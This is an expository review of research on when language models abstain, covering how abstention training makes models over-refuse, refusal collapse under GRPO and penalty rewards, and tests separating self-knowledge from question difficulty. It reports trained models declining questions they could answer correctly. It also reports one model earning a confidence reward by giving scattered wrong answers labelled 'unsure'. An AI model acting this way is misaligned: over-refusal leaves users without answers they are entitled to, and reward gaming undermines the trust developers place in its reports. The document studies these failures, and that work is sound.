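Steering a model could raise abstention by lowering its confidence or by raising the confidence it requires before it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions and warned that some might have no correct option, although every question had one. The model abstained more when they steered it towards low confidence and less when they steered it towards high confidence. They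 attributed the change mainly to a shift in confidence.

The design favours that answer, because the direction was built from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. Pushing along it would naturally shift confidence from one to the other. The distinction also doesn't affect a score, because a model declines the same questions whether every confidence falls by 20 points or the required confidence rises by 20 points.

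Steering may not show why an ordinary model over-abstains. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined an internal feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Strong steering along the feature raised abstention on questions about unfamiliar subjects from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature at one point in the prompt to a high value that it reaches on ordinary text changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Strong steering can therefore cause abstention through a feature that does not cause it in the model's normal processing.

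### Comparing models at the same attempt rate

Two models that decline different numbers of questions are hard to compare, because a worse exchange rate may just mean that one of them declines more. Comparing them at the same attempt rate, or matched coverage, removes this difference. To evaluate a model trained to abstain, a tester makes the version from before that training answer every question and ranks its answers by some measure of confidence. The tester then withholds the least confident answers until both versions have the same attempt rate, and compares the error rates of the remaining answers.

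If the trained model does no better than this simple threshold, training it to abstain has added nothing beyond what the threshold provides. Withholding answers at random wouldn't lower the error rate among the rest, so a model can't beat the threshold by declining more.

Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) compared three methods of abstention training in this way, on three small open models and three factual question sets. Their confidence measure was a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. They also applied the threshold to a version of each model trained only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining. The figures are average error rates among answered questions. Attempt rates match within each row but differ between rows.

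| Training method | Trained to abstain | Original model with threshold | Trained for accuracy, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

Two of the three methods did worse than a threshold on the model they had started from. TruthRL did better than that, but not because it was better at choosing which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues show that the error rate among answers at attempt rate *a* is exactly

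*e* / *a* − *G* − *P* × (1 − *a*) / *a*,

where *e* is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G* is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number of right answers it turned wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *P* is abstention precision, judged by the original model's answers. A threshold changes no answers, so its *G* is zero.

TruthRL's precision averaged 84.3%, compared with 84.6% for a threshold based on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from *G*, which averaged 5.1%, meaning that it had learned to answer better. Someone who saw only its lower error rate could easily have mistaken this improvement for better self-knowledge.

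A threshold based on the average probability of the words in an answer had a precision of only 59.5%, and TruthRL would have looked far more selective against that weaker baseline. A fair comparison therefore requires a strong confidence measure, but an outsider testing a commercial model may lack both the original version and access to its activations.

The model trained for accuracy had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, with a modest average lead of 1.5 points across all 27. The threshold also has a practical advantage because a developer can change it at any time. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its attempt rate moved by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

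A poor threshold can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, first filtered the answers of Qwen3-14B by the model's own estimate of whether each was correct. They then trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong. With the selector, the share of TriviaQA questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. For every 100 questions, the selector released about 26 correct answers, compared with 16 under the original filter, with between four and five wrong ones in both cases. On NQ-Open, a second question set, the same selector still scored worse than declining every question.

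## How training produces models that decline too much

Developers train models to say "I don't know" mainly so that they make fewer things up. Most use supervised tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses, or reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own responses and a program rewards the better ones. Either method can unintentionally produce a model that declines as often as MiniCPM5-1B.

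### Relabelling wrong answers

R-Tuning, which did worse than a simple confidence threshold in the comparison above, is a supervised method. The developer asks the original model every question in a training set, replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and then trains the model on the edited set. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that this kind of relabelling cut accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions.

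Zhu and colleagues attribute excessive declining to conflicting training labels. A model can represent two questions almost identically but happen to get one right and the other wrong, so the questions receive opposite labels. When the researchers compared the model's internal representations, they found that many questions labelled "I don't know" were nearly identical to ones the model was supposed to answer.

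When a model can't tell a group of questions apart, the mix of labels determines whether it learns to answer or decline them. Suppose 80% of the questions are labeled "I don't know". Training then pushes the model to give that response a probability of 80% on every question in the group, including those it knows. If it always gives its most likely response, it declines them all. The training sets of Zhu and colleagues had this ratio, with four "I don't know" examples for every real answer. With the opposite ratio, the model would try to answer them all. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Purging the Gray Zone* when they varied the mix in a set of 20,000 examples. A larger share of real answers raised both accuracy and hallucination.

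Labels can also go out of date, because tuning changes what a model can answer. In a rehearsal run, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. Its chance of being right rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that chance had been below one half. Fixed "I don't know" labels would have trained it to decline questions it was getting better at. This matters less for open-ended questions, since the share of such questions that improved on TriviaQA was 12% to 23%.

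Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the training set. It keeps real answers for the questions the model got right with the most certainty. It uses "I don't know" only for questions the model got wrong with low certainty and didn't improve on in the rehearsal. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns, calculated from these percentages, show how many correct answers were lost for each error avoided.

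| Test set | Original, right / wrong | Plain relabelling | CRaFT | Lost per error avoided, CRaFT | Random declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| ARC | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 0.96 | 4.1 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

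CRaFT was designed to reduce over-abstention, but across two models and four test sets it kept fewer correct answers than plain relabelling in seven of eight comparisons. It made fewer errors mostly because it declined more. On Natural Questions, which was not in the training data, Llama 3 trained with CRaFT lost correct answers at almost the same rate as a model declining at random.

The evaluation can detect this. Zhu and colleagues' score works out as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with the wrong ones multiplied by the original model's ratio of right to wrong. Declining everything scores 0, and so on average does declining at random. CRaFT scored 34.0 on MMLU and 0.4 on Natural Questions. (The score can also rise because a model has learned new answers, so it isn't a pure measure of selectivity.)

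### What an abstention earns

Suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *r* for abstaining. A model with a chance *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p* by answering, so declining gives a higher reward whenever *p* is below *r*. If a wrong answer gets −1 instead, declining is better whenever *p* is below (1 + *r*) / 2. With the first set of rewards, an *r* of 0.05 seems harmless, because a model that maximised its reward would decline only when its chance of being right was below 5%.

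Training doesn't necessarily reach that result. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question and compares them. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, give the standard formula, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. Suppose a group has seven wrong answers and one refusal:

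- The mean reward is *r* / 8.
- The standard deviation is *r*√7 / 8.
- The refusal's advantage is (*r* − *r* / 8) ÷ (*r*√7 / 8) = √7, or about 2.65.

The reward *r* cancels out, so a refusal worth 0.05 gets the same advantage as one worth 0.9, or as a single right answer among seven wrong ones. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this would matter only if *r* were also tiny. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage would be 0.04 for the refusal worth 0.05, compared with 0.88 for the single right answer.

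If the group also contains a right answer, training can discourage the refusal. With one right answer, one refusal worth 0.05 and six wrong answers, the advantages are about 2.64, −0.25 and −0.40, so the model learns to refuse less. The danger of training it to refuse too much is therefore greatest early on, when it is rarely right. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, seven attempts all fail about 70% of the time.

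Once a model refuses most of the time, the same division makes it hard for training to reverse this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that a single answer in a group of refusals gets an advantage that doesn't depend on the size of the reward. In a group of eight, the advantage is +√7 if the answer is right and −√7 if it is wrong. Answering then becomes more common only on questions that the model gets right more than half the time, although a reward of 0.05 for refusing was supposed to set this threshold at 5%.

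### A search agent that stopped answering

Zhang, Fan and colleagues reported a collapse of this kind in *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. Their version of GRPO uses groups of 16 answers, standardises the reward for the final answer separately and doubles the result. A single refusal among 15 wrong answers therefore gets 2 × √15, or about 7.7, again whatever *r* is. They also reward citing the right documents, which could offset this if the wrong answers cite useful documents and the refusal doesn't.

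The table gives the percentages of questions answered correctly and refused, averaged over three test sets.

| Reward for refusing | From scratch, right / refused | After supervised tuning, right / refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3 / 1.7 | 55.2 / 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.0 / 99.9 | |
| 0.10 | 0.0 / 99.9 | |
| 0.20 | 0.0 / 92.1 | 48.8 / 23.9 |
| 0.80 | | 42.6 / 44.1 |

A reward of 0.05 turned a model that could have learned to answer half the questions into one that answered none correctly. Models first trained on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model didn't collapse, even at a reward of 0.80. This fits the calculation, because those models presumably found right answers more often from the start.

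Changing the training data instead of the reward also had unpredictable effects. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model trained from scratch refused 52.2% of test questions and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. Its refusals were more selective than random declining, losing about 0.5 correct answers per error avoided, compared with 0.9. The same mix hardly affected the model that had started with supervised tuning, which refused 1.8% of test questions.

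Zhang, Fan and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for refusing separately for each question. It first measures how often the model gets the question right (*p*), then gives a reward of 1 − *p*^γ for refusing, where γ is a setting they call "courage". It also lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than expected. At their preferred γ of 0.2, and ignoring that adjustment, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when *p* is below about 25%. Refusing a question that the model gets right nine times in ten brings a reward of only 0.02.

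With this method, the model that had started with supervised tuning answered 52.9% of questions correctly and refused 19.2%. Compared with giving no reward for refusing, the method lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and errors by 15.7 points. That is about 0.15 correct answers lost for each error avoided. The fixed reward of 0.20 led to about the same number of errors, but only 48.8% of answers were correct. Training from scratch with AWA-RL didn't collapse either, ending at 45.9% correct and 24.6% refused.

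All the test questions had answers, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues used the F-score, which blind declining can't raise. The score's increase from 55.6 to 58.5 therefore required better choices about which questions to decline, or better answers. They don't report how many questions the model refused despite knowing the answer. They warn that rewards based on past success could make an agent decline by topic, refusing more questions about minority cultures and other subjects it knows less about.

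### Raising the reward on two small models

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B with different rewards for abstaining. The models answered multiple-choice medical questions with an added "I don't know" option, and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table's second column is calculated from the rewards, and the last two give percentages.

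| Reward for "I don't know" | Declining pays below | Granite 2B, right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B, right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with a reward for abstaining. Accuracy could explain the difference just as well. When required to answer, Granite got 47% right and Qwen got 67.5%. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would earn the most by declining everything once the threshold passed its average accuracy. The threshold passes Granite's accuracy between the second and third rows, where its abstentions jump from 7% to 78%. It doesn't pass Qwen's at any of the four rewards.

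Qwen was somewhat good at choosing which questions to decline. At a reward of 0.3, it lost about 0.9 correct answers for each error it avoided, compared with 2.1 for declining at random. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table may be noise.

One of their measures, "abstention recall", can't reveal a collapse. It is the number of abstentions divided by abstentions plus wrong answers, which equals 1 minus AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate when no answer is partly correct. The Granite model that declined everything scores 100%, while the Qwen model that still got 48% right scores 80%. They also report accuracy, which does reveal the collapse.

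They also tried supervised tuning before reinforcement learning, with "I don't know" as the label for a random 30% of the training questions. After this tuning and reinforcement learning with a reward of 0, Granite declined 73% of the test questions and got 48% of the rest right. That is about the same accuracy as when it answered everything, so it seems to have learned to decline at random.

### Known questions that go quiet

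A collapse can happen without GRPO's standardisation. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty for wrong answers, using a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points on average.

The researchers then tested the model on 500 other questions of the easy kind. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer fell from 100% to under 1% in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. This is unusually direct evidence of over-abstention, because the test measures what the model knows and what it declines on the same questions.

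Che and colleagues traced the cause with a control run in which the hard questions no longer contributed a reward signal. That model kept answering the easy questions. The penalties on hard questions had apparently reduced willingness to answer questions in general. This fits the steering experiments, which also suggested a general reluctance.

A developer might mistake this for progress, because the model's average reward rises from below zero to zero as it stops answering. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, also weakens as refusing becomes nearly certain. A larger model with 7 billion parameters stopped answering by step 10 and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. By comparison, Zhang, Fan and colleagues plot about 90 steps for their search agent.

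The experiment made a collapse into refusal likely, because the researchers chose the mix of questions and forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first word. TruthRL uses similar rewards without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest this may be because answering TruthRL's training questions earns more reward on average than refusing.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers also matters when training doesn't standardise rewards. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model that got 70% of grade-school maths problems right. For that model, declining everything scores better than answering everything once a wrong answer loses more than about 2.3 points. With a penalty four times that threshold, the model declined at least 99% of problems in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before this training.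 With a penalty about 1.25 times the threshold, it kept answering, probably because it was improving quickly enough for answering to score better than declining.

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove refusal from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. After training, the developer withholds low-confidence answers. The share of the easy questions that the model would answer rose from 47% to about 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and reached 98% for the larger one. The confidence reports also became more accurate, which suggests that the rise was not just a general increase in willingness to answer.

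### Rewarding confidence answer by answer

An and Xu also have the model answer every question, but it must add "sure" or "unsure" to each answer, and they count "unsure" as an abstention. The model answers each question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The model earns a reward for saying "sure" if at least five of the ten answers agree with that answer, and for saying "unsure" if fewer do. It earns a separate reward for correct answers.

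Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on three others. They labeled each test question "known" if the original model had answered it correctly and "unknown" if it had not, then combined an F1 for answering known questions with an F1 for declining unknown ones. Declining everything scores 0 on this combined F1. The last column shows the calculated score for declining half the questions at random.

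| Test set | Accuracy before | After R-Tuning | After An and Xu's method | Combined F1, R-Tuning / An and Xu | Combined F1, half at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 49.5 / 70.8 | 46 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% | 43.5 / 61.3 | 48 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% | 39.5 / 62.3 | 48 |

R-Tuning lost well over half of the model's correct answers on all three datasets, but only about a sixth on the kind of question it trained on. A developer who tested only on that kind of question would have missed most of the loss. An and Xu's method lost much less, and its F1 scores are higher than random declining would produce, but it still lost about two-fifths of the correct answers on Natural Questions.

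When An and Xu removed the reward for correct answers, a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, abstained on almost every TriviaQA question. It could earn the full confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and labeling each one "unsure".

### Choosing labels from internal signals

An, Lou and colleagues returned to relabelling but used a probe on the model's activations to decide which questions the model knew. Their method, GeoDe, trains only on the quarter of the questions where the probe is most certain. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B's F1 on known questions was 54.0 with GeoDe and 47.0 with R-Tuning, while its F1 on unknown questions stayed at about 78. The model therefore answered more of the questions it knew without answering many more unknown ones.

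The results were less consistent when the model had a passage containing the answer. The original model got 71.2% of these questions right and 28.8% wrong. Tuning on the probe's labels without the filter gave 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong, and adding the filter gave 51.5% and 9.2%. The filter therefore lost 4.2 correct answers per error avoided, only slightly better than the 5.2 expected from withholding answers at random. In a second version, where the probe read the model's answer as well as the question, the filter slightly improved both percentages.

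An, Lou and colleagues also tested GeoDe on three sets containing only unanswerable questions. With the probe that read only the question, Llama 3 8B declined between 92% and 99% of each set, and Qwen3-8B between 68% and 95%. A model that declined every question would have scored 100%, so these results can't show whether the models decline selectively. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of tuning inherently risks over-abstention.

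### One missing phone rate

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, November 2026) changed how often a model abstains by training it on a single problem, which asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. Li and Gu instructed a frozen copy of the model to abstain if a question was unanswerable, then trained the uninstructed model to match the copy's word probabilities. The training took ten updates with 32 attempts each.

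| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| After training | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

In a test of 744 questions, the trained model declined about 158 more unanswerable questions and got about 12 fewer answerable ones right. A model that declined blindly could not have such different abstention rates on the two kinds of question. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the training problem, the gain disappeared, so it came from the missing information and not just from more training.

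The test measures whether a model notices that a question lacks information, which is different from noticing that it doesn't know a fact. Before training, Qwen3-4B pointed out the missing information in its written reasoning for nearly four in five of the unanswerable questions, but still answered 43% of those. Training cut that to 4.5%. Li and Gu warn that further updates on the same problem gradually make the models decline more of the hard science questions that have answers.

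## Telling self-knowledge from a judgement about the question

A model that declines the right questions within every topic may still be judging the questions rather than its own knowledge. If a user asks where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born, the model could decline simply because the question looks obscure. Someone who had never used the model could guess for the same reason that it would answer wrongly. The botanist's obscurity is a question-side cue, a feature of the question that predicts errors without any information about what this particular model knows.

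*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) draws the same distinction. Confidence is specific to one model and its response, while difficulty describes a question relative to a population of solvers. A model can choose well which questions to decline by estimating difficulty alone, as long as the same questions are hard for it as for other solvers.

### Why both produce the same abstentions

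Suppose models A and B each get 500 of 1,000 questions right when they have to answer. Both are right on 400 questions and both are wrong on another 400. Of the remaining 200, only A gets 100 right, and only B gets the other 100 right.

Suppose one version of model A judges difficulty perfectly but has no information about its own abilities. It answers the questions both models get right and declines those both get wrong. On the contested questions, which only one model gets right, it decides at random with equal odds, because nothing in the questions shows which model that is. A second version uses information about its own abilities and correctly decides whether to answer 90% of the time on every kind of question.

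| Questions declined | Both right (400) | Both wrong (400) | Only A right (100) | Only B right (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judges difficulty | 0 | 400 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| A consults its knowledge | 40 | 360 | 10 | 90 | 500 |

Each version avoids 450 errors and gives up 50 correct answers. Both have a net score of +40, abstention precision and recall of 90%, and an over-abstention rate of 10%. Unlike in the earlier two-topic example, splitting the results by topic may not help, since contested questions can occur in every topic. The versions' results differ only when a tester sorts the questions by which model knows the answer.

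A judge of difficulty can do better when two models agree more often. If they agree on a share *g* of the questions, an ideal judge decides correctly (1 + *g*) / 2 of the time, which is 90% when *g* is 80%.

### Subtracting what the question gives away

Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a model's apparent self-awareness an outsider could reproduce from the question alone. They call this the approximate question-side effect, and measure it as follows:

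1. Llama 3 8B answers a set of factual questions, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The researchers record the model's activations just before it starts to answer. They train a probe to predict from these activations whether the answer will be right.
3. They give the same questions to sBERT, a tiny language model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. A separate classifier learns to predict from these numbers whether Llama will be right. It has no access to Llama's activations.
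4. They subtract this classifier's score from the probe's. The remainder is their estimate of Llama's awareness of its own knowledge.

The researchers assume that the sBERT classifier can use only cues in the question, because sBERT can pick up a question's subject and form but stores few facts. Across six datasets, this classifier had AUROCs between 67% and 83%. Earlier work had reported AUROCs above 80% on such datasets as evidence that models know what they know.

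The table compares the probe with a question-only classifier on four of the datasets. In some versions, the researchers trained the classifiers on one group of topics and tested them on others, or removed questions with only two possible answers. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the probe's lead over chance (50%) that the question-only classifier matches.

| Test set | AUROC from Llama's activations | AUROC from the question | Remainder | Share explained by the question |
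|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 88.8% | 82.6% | 6.2 | 84% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 70.3% | 57.6% | 12.8 | 37% |
| Explain (long answers) | 84.7% | 69.4% | 15.3 | 56% |
| Explain, new topics | 68.6% | 61.9% | 6.7 | 64% |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 73.2% | 55.4% | 17.8 | 23% |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions, new topics | 72.8% | 61.6% | 11.2 | 51% |

ParaRel is the most extreme case. Llama gets nearly everything right in some ParaRel subjects and nearly everything wrong in others, so a classifier that recognises the subject can predict most errors. With Llama 3 70B, the remainder is even smaller, at 2.9 points.

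Other cues come from how people built the datasets. A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. Some questions have several correct answers, but the answer key lists only one. For example, Daniel Bernoulli worked in more than one field, but the key accepts only "physics". A classifier can learn which kinds of question have faulty keys and predict that an answer will be marked wrong even when it is correct.

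Testing on new topics removes some of these cues. On ParaRel, it lowered the total by 18 points but doubled the remainder. Seo and colleagues interpret this as the probe relying more on the model's own state once the shortcuts are gone. On Explain, though, the remainder fell by more than half. A much simpler signal did slightly better than the probe on ParaRel's new topics. When the researchers told Llama to answer in one word, the probabilities of its most likely first words predicted correctness with an AUROC of 73.1%.

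The subtraction can underestimate or overestimate self-knowledge. A model that is aware of its own ignorance will often be ignorant of the things that look obscure, and the method credits all of that overlap to the question. But sBERT is too small to know how famous most people and places are. A larger outside model could judge obscurity better, so part of the remainder may still be a judgement about the question. The probe also measures only what information is present in the activations, and the model might not use any of it when deciding whether to decline.

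### Cues that carry over to new questions

Another common check is whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. Many don't, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) suggests shortcuts such as answer length and phrasing as one possible reason. Even its improved probes reached AUROCs of only 57% to 68% on PopQA.

Some probes do transfer to other datasets. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after a model had read a trivia question but before it started to answer. The probes predicted success on several other knowledge datasets, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that the signal reflected more than the quirks of one dataset. That seems right, but it doesn't establish self-knowledge, because obscure facts are hard in every dataset,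 and a probe that detected only a general sense of obscurity would transfer too.

Models do seem to have a general sense of how hard a question is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple probe can predict how hard a problem is for people (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) more accurately than how often the model itself solves it (0.40 to 0.64). A probe that predicts a model's errors may therefore be using a general estimate of difficulty stored in the model.

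### Asking another model

A stricter test replaces sBERT with a model about as capable as the one being tested. Researchers train models A and B on the same record of A's graded answers to predict whether A will be right. If A has private information about its own knowledge, it should predict better than B, whereas the two should do about equally well if both rely on the question's difficulty.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of this test at Anthropic. They trained models to estimate their own probability of answering a question correctly, before seeing any proposed answer. Trained only on TriviaQA, their largest model reached an AUROC of 86.4% on new trivia questions and 62.4% on grade-school maths. The estimates also responded to context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013,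 the model's estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

An outsider could also tell that the article makes the question easier. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, so they compared two models of the same size and design trained on different data. They looked only at TriviaQA questions that just one of the models got right, 650 for one model and 826 for the other.

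| Average predicted chance of being right | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, about itself | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B, about itself | 40.9% | 47.7% |

General difficulty can't explain this table, because it would rank the two groups of questions in the same order for both models, but the order reverses. Some of the signal must be specific to each model, though only about six percentage points. When the researchers trained each model on the other's record, B predicted its own correctness better than A did (AUROC 87.2% against 84.6%), but both predicted A's equally well.

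Work with larger models was less encouraging. Xiao, Patil and colleagues, in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first released in 2025), trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on MMLU exam questions. When the predictor could read Llama's answers, Qwen was better than Llama at telling which were right. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the material, since it gets 83.5% of the questions right and Llama gets 78.3%. A model that knows the subject can spot mistakes without any insight into the model that made them, so Llama may still have some self-knowledge. But the result shows that knowing the subject can help more than self-knowledge in predicting which answers are right.

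Hiding the answers removes that advantage. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model.

Their other experiments better support the idea that predicting correctness is largely a shared skill. They trained the small Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models at once. On average, its AUROC was 4.1 points higher than that of predictors trained only on the model being predicted. On MMLU, it also beat Llama3-70B's own confidence in its answers by 26.5 points. Training on other models' graded answers would have helped little if each model's mistakes were mostly specific to that model.

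### Questions on which models disagree

The predictors could tie even if model A has some private knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that a probe on model B can predict A's success by detecting whether B knows the answer. When both models are right or both are wrong, B's private knowledge substitutes for A's.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. For each model, the researchers trained one probe on its own activations and others on the other models' activations, using only the question in every case. Across the full tests, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

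They then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed. On factual questions, the model's own probe now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On maths problems, it still had no advantage.

The researchers think this is because whether a model remembers a fact depends on that model, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on its structure, which any model can read. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the earliest layers and grew between roughly a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, where models appear to retrieve facts.

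The surviving signal is small. Ashuach and colleagues report an advantage of about 5%, measured as the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closed. When they repeated the test with the larger Qwen3-32B as another comparison model, the three original models' own probes led by 1.5 to 3.4 AUROC points on TriviaQA. The published figures imply that these probes had AUROCs of roughly 50% to 57% on the contested questions, so some were barely better than chance.

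The design keeps those figures low. Because the probes trained on all the questions, they learned mainly cues that work when the models agree and are useless when the models disagree. Training on only the contested questions would have let a peer's probe score well by predicting its own model's result and reversing it. A better method might therefore extract more private information, but these results don't show how much more there is.

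### Before and after an attempt

Abstention depends on what a model does with such a signal. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* by asking 20 models directly. In one task, they took reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset, removed the passages, and asked each model whether it could answer without them. For every pair of models, they checked whether the one that said yes was more likely to be right than the one that said no.

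The correlation was only 0.037 on SQuAD, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. In six of seven comparisons, a poll of all the models also predicted a model's success better than its own self-assessment did. For example, averaging every model's yes or no predicted which SQuAD questions Claude 3 Haiku would get right with an AUROC of 75.0%, compared with 62.2% for asking Haiku itself 20 times.

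The models were good at recognising very easy and very hard questions, but even their shared sense of difficulty was poor for the questions in between. Across all SQuAD questions, their common confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with their common performance. Excluding the questions on which nearly all models agreed lowered the correlation to 0.23.

One benchmark of maths problems seemed to be an exception, but some models had started solving the problem when the researchers asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they wanted to measure whether a model can assess an ability without using it. For abstention, though, it is acceptable for a model to try a question before declining it.

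A model's confidence after an attempt contains information beyond the difficulty of the task. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, had four models solve tasks in reasoning, coding and computer use, then state their confidence. They rated each task by how many of the other three models succeeded at it, and compared right and wrong attempts only on tasks with the same rating. The stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of about 74%. A method that also looked up how often the model had succeeded on similar tasks when it stated similar confidence reached 79%.

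Three other models rate difficulty only coarsely, so some differences in difficulty probably remain. A failed attempt may also contain signs of trouble that any reader could notice. But the model's own history did matter, since replacing it with another model's record of the same tasks lowered the AUROC by three to six points on five of six datasets. The other model's record showed which tasks were hard, but not the mistakes peculiar to the original model.

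### Predicting one's own behaviour

The most cited positive evidence for introspection is about predicting what a model will say, not whether it will be right. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second character of their response to a given prompt. They also trained each model to predict another model's responses, using the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

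More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, without telling it what had changed. Its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old in 21.7%, so it hadn't just memorised facts about itself.

The advantage had limits. Models couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the main character in a story they would write, and they had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer under pressure from the user. Binder and colleagues also note that whether an answer is true depends on the world, to which a model has no direct access. A model could therefore predict its exact answer without knowing that the answer is wrong.

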